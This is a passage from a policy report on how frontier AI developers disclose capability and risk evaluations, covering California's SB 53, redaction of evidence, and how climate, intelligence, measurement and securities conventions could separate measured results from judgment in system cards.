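The public may see little of this, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the developer publishes a summary only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The developer can also remove commercially sensitive information from the summary. The Code could therefore make it clear to the AI Office which claims are measured and which are inferred, without making this any clearer to anyone else.

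### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. California was the first US state to pass a law aimed specifically at advanced AI (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). The act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

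A covered developer has to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use internally.

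SB 53 does not require developers to report error bars, elicitation details, safety margins, or what would have changed their conclusions. A developer could comply with a single paragraph that mixes test scores, guesses and reassurance.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

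The exemption makes sense for extrapolations, because an honest and careful forecast can turn out wrong. A company would find it harder to defend a reported score that contradicted its own test logs. The law doesn't distinguish extrapolations from measured results, but a court could do so when deciding whether a statement was reasonable, as the law requires. That requirement also gives developers a reason to record how they reached their extrapolations.

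It may also reward vagueness. A developer worried about liability might write "the risk is low" instead of the more informative "the chance is below 1 in 10,000". The specific claim could prove false or unreasonable, but hardly anything could disprove the vague one if nobody has defined "low".

Even a precise statement can be hard to challenge. To challenge Anthropic's claim that none of its survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the AI research threshold, the attorney general would have to consider whether the one missing answer was material and whether Anthropic's reading of that person's view was reasonable. METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had shown it private information.

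Critics say the main weakness of California's SB 53 is that it lacks a strong requirement for third-party verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without one, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cites a report commissioned by California's governor, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to the tobacco industry's record of distorting what the public knew. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also finds that the law doesn't require independent audits. It calls the volume of disclosure strong but notes that the law doesn't check whether readers understand what is disclosed.

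*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favorable to SB 53. It came out in November, about a year after the law passed. The report describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step", but they think California needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models. They also think the state has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

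The case for collecting evidence first is reasonable, but evidence that companies select and summarize themselves is a poor basis for later rules unless someone can check it. Few people are qualified to do so. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

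Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the information these standards call for. Even one sample question from a test of a model's weapons knowledge could help someone with harmful intent or end up in training data, and elicitation methods can help attackers and competitors.

Under STREAM, a developer can black out the sensitive parts of a question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 report on biological threats. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question contaminates a test far less than publishing all of it. A developer loses no points for omitting a detail that has to stay secret if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. SB 53 also allows redactions, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can, and must keep the original text for five years.

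These answers are good but limited. A third party's statement helps only if it specifies what the third party examined and concluded. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We have reviewed the elicitation", and they would face the same problem as with METR's redacted study of research speed.

One objection to reporting standards is that they add work for safety teams already under severe time pressure, sometimes with only days between the final tests and the release. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a developer can answer many of the criteria in a few sentences and needs to give shared details only once. Outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best, and a three-page template is available. This reply is convincing for facts about a test that a company has already run, such as the number of questions, because whoever ran the test already knows them.

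Human baselines take time and money, so STREAM lets developers leave them out if they explain why, and expense is an acceptable reason. Advance registration is quick to write down but can be hard to agree on, because staff have to decide what would count as dangerous before they see the results. It is worth doing even when a release is close. STREAM also requires developers to say how long their staff had to consider the results, which would let readers see when a conclusion was rushed.

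Reed and colleagues want developers to register a non-binding, indicative set of results that would signal much higher risk, and they expect companies to revise their interpretation when they learn something new. This leaves room for cases where a developer might object that a fixed rule would force a bad decision, for example when a model like Mythos 5 misses a cut-off because its answers are short. Anthropic could have set the 0.80 cut-off aside and explained why, and readers would have seen both the original plan and the reason for abandoning it.

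### Adoption in late 2026

Transparency laws are spreading faster than detailed reporting standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes their core elements as an inspiration for a possible federal law. Much of California's SB 53 consists of practices that the large companies already claimed to follow, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* This probably made the law easier to pass, but it also means the law did little to improve the best reports.

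Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires developers to use STREAM, Evaluation Cards or Audit Cards, though the Code overlaps heavily with STREAM. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused to sign. Evaluation Cards can spread without the developers' cooperation, and an integration with Hugging Face is in development.

California has also started to build a system of auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the law SB 813, which creates government-approved auditors that companies may choose to use. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle liability. The state has until May 2027 to set criteria for approving these auditors. A separate law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards of independence and reporting from 2029. Neither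 law requires a developer to have an audit. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to recommend, by November 16, whether independent verification should become mandatory.

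## How other fields separate fact from judgment, with a worked AI example

Laboratories, climate scientists, intelligence analysts and companies that sell shares all publish documents that mix observations with inferences. Each has a convention for telling the two apart. All four conventions are older than the first AI safety framework, but parts of each would work in a system card with little change.

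### Type A and Type B uncertainty

The standard guide to uncertainty in measurement is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from a joint committee of international bodies for measurement, chemistry, physics and technical standards. It classifies uncertainties by the method used to estimate them. A *Type A* evaluation uses statistical analysis of repeated observations, and a *Type B* evaluation uses anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments.

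Suppose a laboratory weighs a sample ten times and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 mg. The standard error of their average is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095 mg, which is a Type A uncertainty. According to the certificate for the balance, its readings may also be off by up to 0.2 mg in either direction. If every error in that range is equally likely, its standard deviation is 0.2/√3, or about 0.115 mg, which is Type B. The laboratory combines them like this:

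combined uncertainty = √(0.095² + 0.115²) ≈ 0.15 mg

It then reports the total, lists the components, and explains how it found each one. More weighings would reduce only the Type A part.

The same arithmetic works for a test score. If a model passes 63 of 100 tasks, chance alone gives a standard error of 4.8 points. If the developer also thinks its graders could be too harsh or too lenient by up to 5 points, that judgment adds a Type B component of 5/√3, or 2.9 points. The combined standard uncertainty is 5.6 points, and the 95% interval widens from ±9.5 points to ±11.

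Weak elicitation needs different treatment because it can only lower scores. Under the guide, people correct for a known one-sided error before they combine uncertainties. A developer who believed that more elicitation effort would add between 0 and 20 points, with every value equally likely, would add 10 to the measured score of 63 and get 73 ± 16. The corrected score is an extrapolation based on a guess about the elicitation gap, so the developer would still have to publish the measured score.

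### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for how probable something is and another for how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. Each *likelihood* term stands for a fixed range of probabilities. *Confidence* runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. Confidence is not a probability, so someone can have very high confidence that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on a six.

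R Street's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) lists a finding from the IPCC's sixth assessment that the world's land and oceans, which now absorb carbon, are "very unlikely" to become a source of it by 2100. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 10%.

Authors also have to give a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If one finding depends on another, they should assess the two separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Anthropic could have asked the employees who thought Opus 4.6 might replace a junior researcher to do the same when it followed up with them.

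### Information, assumptions and judgments in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies wrote down their rules for analysis after the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. A research paper from the National Intelligence University names that estimate as one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and a directive on analytic standards followed in 2007.

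The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), in 2015. It requires analysts to clearly distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the judgment.

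Suppose a satellite photographs six trucks outside a warehouse. Analysts have seen such trucks carry only missiles, so they conclude that the warehouse probably contains missiles. The photograph is information, the belief that these six trucks carry missiles is an assumption, and the conclusion about the warehouse is a judgment. If such trucks turn out to deliver food as well, the judgment loses its support, but the photograph is still accurate.

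ODNI also prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. METR came close to this when it wrote of Claude Mythos 5.2 that "we are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. "Uncertain" could mean that the probability was not very low, or that METR had too little evidence to be sure of its estimate. METR had API access and some information from Anthropic, so either reading is plausible. METR would have been clearer if it had given a probability range in one sentence and explained in another how confident it was in that range.

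ODNI and the IPCC assign different numbers to the same words.

| Term | IPCC | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". In Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, "unlikely" covered everything below 50%. A developer that uses these words therefore has to choose a scale and publish it.

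Neither scale is fine enough for catastrophic risks. A one in a million chance of a global catastrophe and a one in 200 chance both get the IPCC's lowest term, and ODNI's scale has no term for anything below 1%. Developers could also attach numbers to words, but they would need numbers that distinguish between probabilities below 1%.

### Forecasts in securities law

US law gives companies a reason to separate forecasts from facts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company has a defense against private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements". These must name important factors that could make actual results differ materially from the forecast. A company also has a defense if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

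"Sales rose 12% last year" is a statement of fact and gets no such protection. "We expect sales to rise 12% next year, unless our main supplier closes its factory" may get it. If the supplier has already closed the factory, a court may decide that the warning was not meaningful, because it presented a past event as only a possibility. When a company puts a fact and a forecast in the same sentence, several federal appeals courts consider the two parts separately.

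In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a company's filing for a share offering can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes a risk is low, but has run no tests that could have shown otherwise, would be in a similar position.

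The protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, where investors have the least experience of the company. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it. METR's view doesn't show that Anthropic's wording was misleading, since "plausible" is a weak term and the company had its own evidence. But it does show why readers need to know whether a warning is about the future or the present.

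### Whether readers understand probability words

Printing a scale helps only if readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the wording conveyed. Some participants had only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's conversion table, and others saw the numerical range printed in each sentence.

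People interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This matters most at the ends of the scale. If someone reads "very likely" as 75%, they allow a 25% chance that the finding is wrong, when the IPCC means 10% at most. Interpretations also varied with people's views on climate change. Printing the numerical range beside each term made interpretations more consistent and closer to the IPCC's definitions.

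Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern. So the result is unlikely to be specific to American volunteers or to English.

Where the numbers appear affects how well readers understand the terms. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the ODNI terms on 924 people online. One group saw the range in brackets after the word, one could open a table in a new window, one could hover over the word to see the range, and a control group saw no numbers. Answers matched the official meaning 32% of the time in the control group and 66% with the range in brackets. The table and the hover text produced no substantial improvement. A glossary at the back of a risk report would probably not help much either.

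Even with the range in brackets, a third of the answers were wrong. Participants in these experiments were mostly not specialists, and people who read system cards closely may do better. But *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports that even experts who had written IPCC reports interpreted the likelihood terms in ways that only partly agreed with the IPCC's guidance. These experts also gave wider probability ranges when a term came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", so they did not fully separate likelihood from confidence.

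### The AI research paragraph of the Opus 5.5 card

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic covers automated AI research in two sentences. They contain four explicit claims and refer to a determination that Anthropic doesn't spell out there. The table below is this report's, not Anthropic's. "Not stated" means the information isn't in the executive summary, though it may be elsewhere in the card.

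| Claim | Kind of statement | Evidence | Conditions | Uncertainty | Who judged | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research capabilities are at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1 | Comparison, probably based on measured results | Not stated | Not stated | "At or slightly above" | Anthropic | Not stated |
| The model is far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers | Judgment call | Not stated | Not stated | "Far" | Anthropic | Not stated |
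| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI | Absence of a finding, with an inference about cause | "Internal measures", not named | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | Measures that did show one (implied) |
| External testing was consistent with the determination | Interpretation of other people's results | External tests, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated |
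| The model is below the AI research threshold (implied) | Determination | The claims above | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated |

In the columns for evidence, conditions, uncertainty and what would change the claim, 14 of the 20 cells are marked "not stated". Readers can use these gaps as a list of what to look for in the rest of the card, where some of the missing information is easy to find. The count doesn't measure Anthropic's failures, because a summary has to leave things out.

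The row on external testing is the easiest to complete. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its five tasks included a constrained version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It drafted the summary and approved the final version after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. The "who judged" cell needs both names because METR interpreted the tests and Anthropic decided that the findings were consistent with its own determination.

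The row on the pace of development leaves out the size of the speedup. Mowshowitz reports that the same system card contained an estimate of at least 1.5-fold. That estimate is compatible with the claim in the summary, but someone who read only the summary could not tell whether AI had made research 1.5 times as fast or had no effect.

In ODNI's terms, the information behind this row is whatever values the internal measures gave, and the judgment is that AI has not doubled the pace. The assumption connecting them is that the measures would have shown a doubling if there had been one. That assumption is doubtful for the AECI, which lags behind a new model's contribution to research.

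Anthropic's policy also counts an *expected* doubling toward the threshold, but the summary covers only what the company's measures show, so the table has no row for a forecast. The summary also refers to acceleration "attributable" to AI, which seems a stricter test than the plausible cause that the policy requires. Anthropic may have considered both points before it reached its determination, but a reader can't confirm this from the summary.

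The measurement guide offers a way to fill in the uncertainty cell. METR's later ratio r of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) and its guess that AI's share s of the increase was about 80% imply a speedup from AI, 1 + s(r − 1), of about 1.7. If we treat the interval for r as symmetric, its standard uncertainty is about 0.33. Suppose that s could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, which gives it a Type B uncertainty of about 0.12. The guide's rule for combining them is

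u = √((0.8 × 0.33)² + (0.9 × 0.12)²) ≈ 0.28

so the 95% interval for the speedup from AI runs from about 1.2 to 2.3. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from r, so a better estimate of AI's share would hardly narrow the interval. The real uncertainty is larger, because METR's interval for r covers only part of it. "About 1.7, and possibly above 2" would tell readers more than a statement that the measures don't show a doubling.

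### Judgment inside the measurements

Some people would object that the exercise rests on a false distinction, because every measurement involves judgment. Someone chose the tasks, wrote the grading rules and decided which runs to exclude. An auditor who marks "63%" as a fact could make those choices harder to notice.

Measurements do depend on judgment, and the measurement guide accepts this. Weighing something, for example, relies on the balance's certificate and on the assumption that every error within its stated range is equally likely. The guide recommends listing such judgments, estimating how much each could affect the result, and including them in the total uncertainty. Its two types, A and B, describe how people evaluated an uncertainty, and a Type B evaluation can be more reliable than a Type A one when there are few observations.

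The objection is therefore a good one against a system that only sorts sentences into "fact" and "opinion", but it is weaker against a table that records the choices about tasks and graders in a column for conditions. It does show that "kind of statement" is the least reliable column. Two careful people could disagree about whether the comparison with Mythos 5.1 is a measured result or a judgment call, because the answer depends on how many tests Anthropic combined and whether it had a rule for combining them. A developer could have two employees fill in that column separately, then publish the rows where they disagreed.

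Whatever one's view of the philosophy, separating the claims helps readers see which ones can be checked by rerunning a test. If an outside laboratory reruns a test and gets 48% instead of 63%, the developer has to explain the difference. No similar procedure exists for checking a judgment such as "far from substituting for our research scientists".

### False precision

Asking for numbers can produce bad ones. Staff who have no idea whether a risk is 1% or 0.001% may write down 0.1% to fill the cell, and readers may then treat that guess as a finding.

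The IPCC matches the precision of a statement to the evidence. If scientists know too little to say whether a quantity is positive or negative, they describe the evidence and the degree of agreement, and assign no confidence level. If they know the direction of an effect or its order of magnitude, they add a confidence level when they can. They give a probability only when they have a basis for one, and a full distribution only when a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts supports it.

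These rules would apply differently to the claims in the Opus 5.5 paragraph. Anthropic could give a range for the pace of research, because it has internal measures and METR has published a range. For the claim about replacing researchers, it might only be able to write that the evidence is limited and agreement among its staff is high. That would still be more informative than "far", without false precision.

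Verbal ratings have the same problem, because readers supply their own numbers. In the control group of Wintle and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds of those numbers were outside the official range. A wide printed range looks less precise than many people's own interpretation of "low".

The objection is strongest for combined figures. The interval of 1.2 to 2.3 depends on a range for AI's share that is no better supported than METR's guess of 80%. Someone who used 40% to 100% would get a somewhat different interval and could defend it just as well. A developer that publishes a combined figure should include the inputs so that readers can substitute their own.

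### Compliance in form only

A company could fill in every cell without revealing anything useful. For example, it could write "internal testing" under evidence, "moderate" under uncertainty, and "significant new information" under what would change the claim.

Companies have an incentive to attach long lists of generic warnings to their forecasts, and courts have had to decide which warnings are specific enough to count as meaningful. Each intelligence agency has to review its own reports against the directive, and ODNI carries out reviews across agencies. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) argues that these reviews can be unreliable because of the scale evaluators use. If labels in AI safety reports had a pass mark, developers would have a reason to write them to meet it.

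Developers can also use labels to escape scrutiny. If regulators were strict about measured results and lenient about judgment calls, a developer could call an unwelcome score part of its "holistic judgment". Auditors could respond as courts do with sentences that mix fact and judgment, and treat anything from a test log as a measured result, whatever the developer called it.

The last column is probably the hardest to fake, because later events can contradict it. People can check whether a company kept a commitment like "We would conclude that the threshold had been crossed if our central estimate of the speedup from AI reached 2", but "New evidence could change our view" doesn't commit the company to anything. An auditor with little time could read only this column and check, for each cell, whether any possible result would meet its condition. STREAM already requires something similar for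 chemical and biological tests.

None of this guarantees good reasoning, since analysts can state their assumptions clearly and still be wrong about a country's weapons. A completed table makes it easier to find where they went wrong, which mainly helps organizations that review their old reports.

### When evidence has to stay secret

The evidence column loses the most when a developer redacts information. In METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, for example, redaction left the main conclusions but removed most of the key evidence. The conditions column can also lose a lot, because a description of a test may reveal how a company trains its models. Other conditions, such as METR's use of five tasks over ten business days, don't help a competitor.

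A developer that redacts evidence shouldn't leave the evidence cell blank. It can still state the type of evidence, which outsiders have seen it, and whether the claim depends on it. METR did much of this in its table of redacted evidence. If even a description would reveal the secret, the cell may contain little more than an outside reviewer's name.

The kind of statement and who made the judgment should nearly always survive redaction, because neither contains technical detail. The description of what would change a claim also survives if the developer writes it in the same terms as the conclusion. For example, "a twofold speedup" reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, but a trigger based on a secret measure of training efficiency might.

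The uncertainty column may be the one developers are most tempted to redact without a good reason. Anthropic left its central estimate of the speedup out of the public August report, but METR later published a ratio with an interval while most of its key evidence stayed secret. A range can be safe to publish even when the data behind it are not, so a developer that withholds the range should have to justify that separately.
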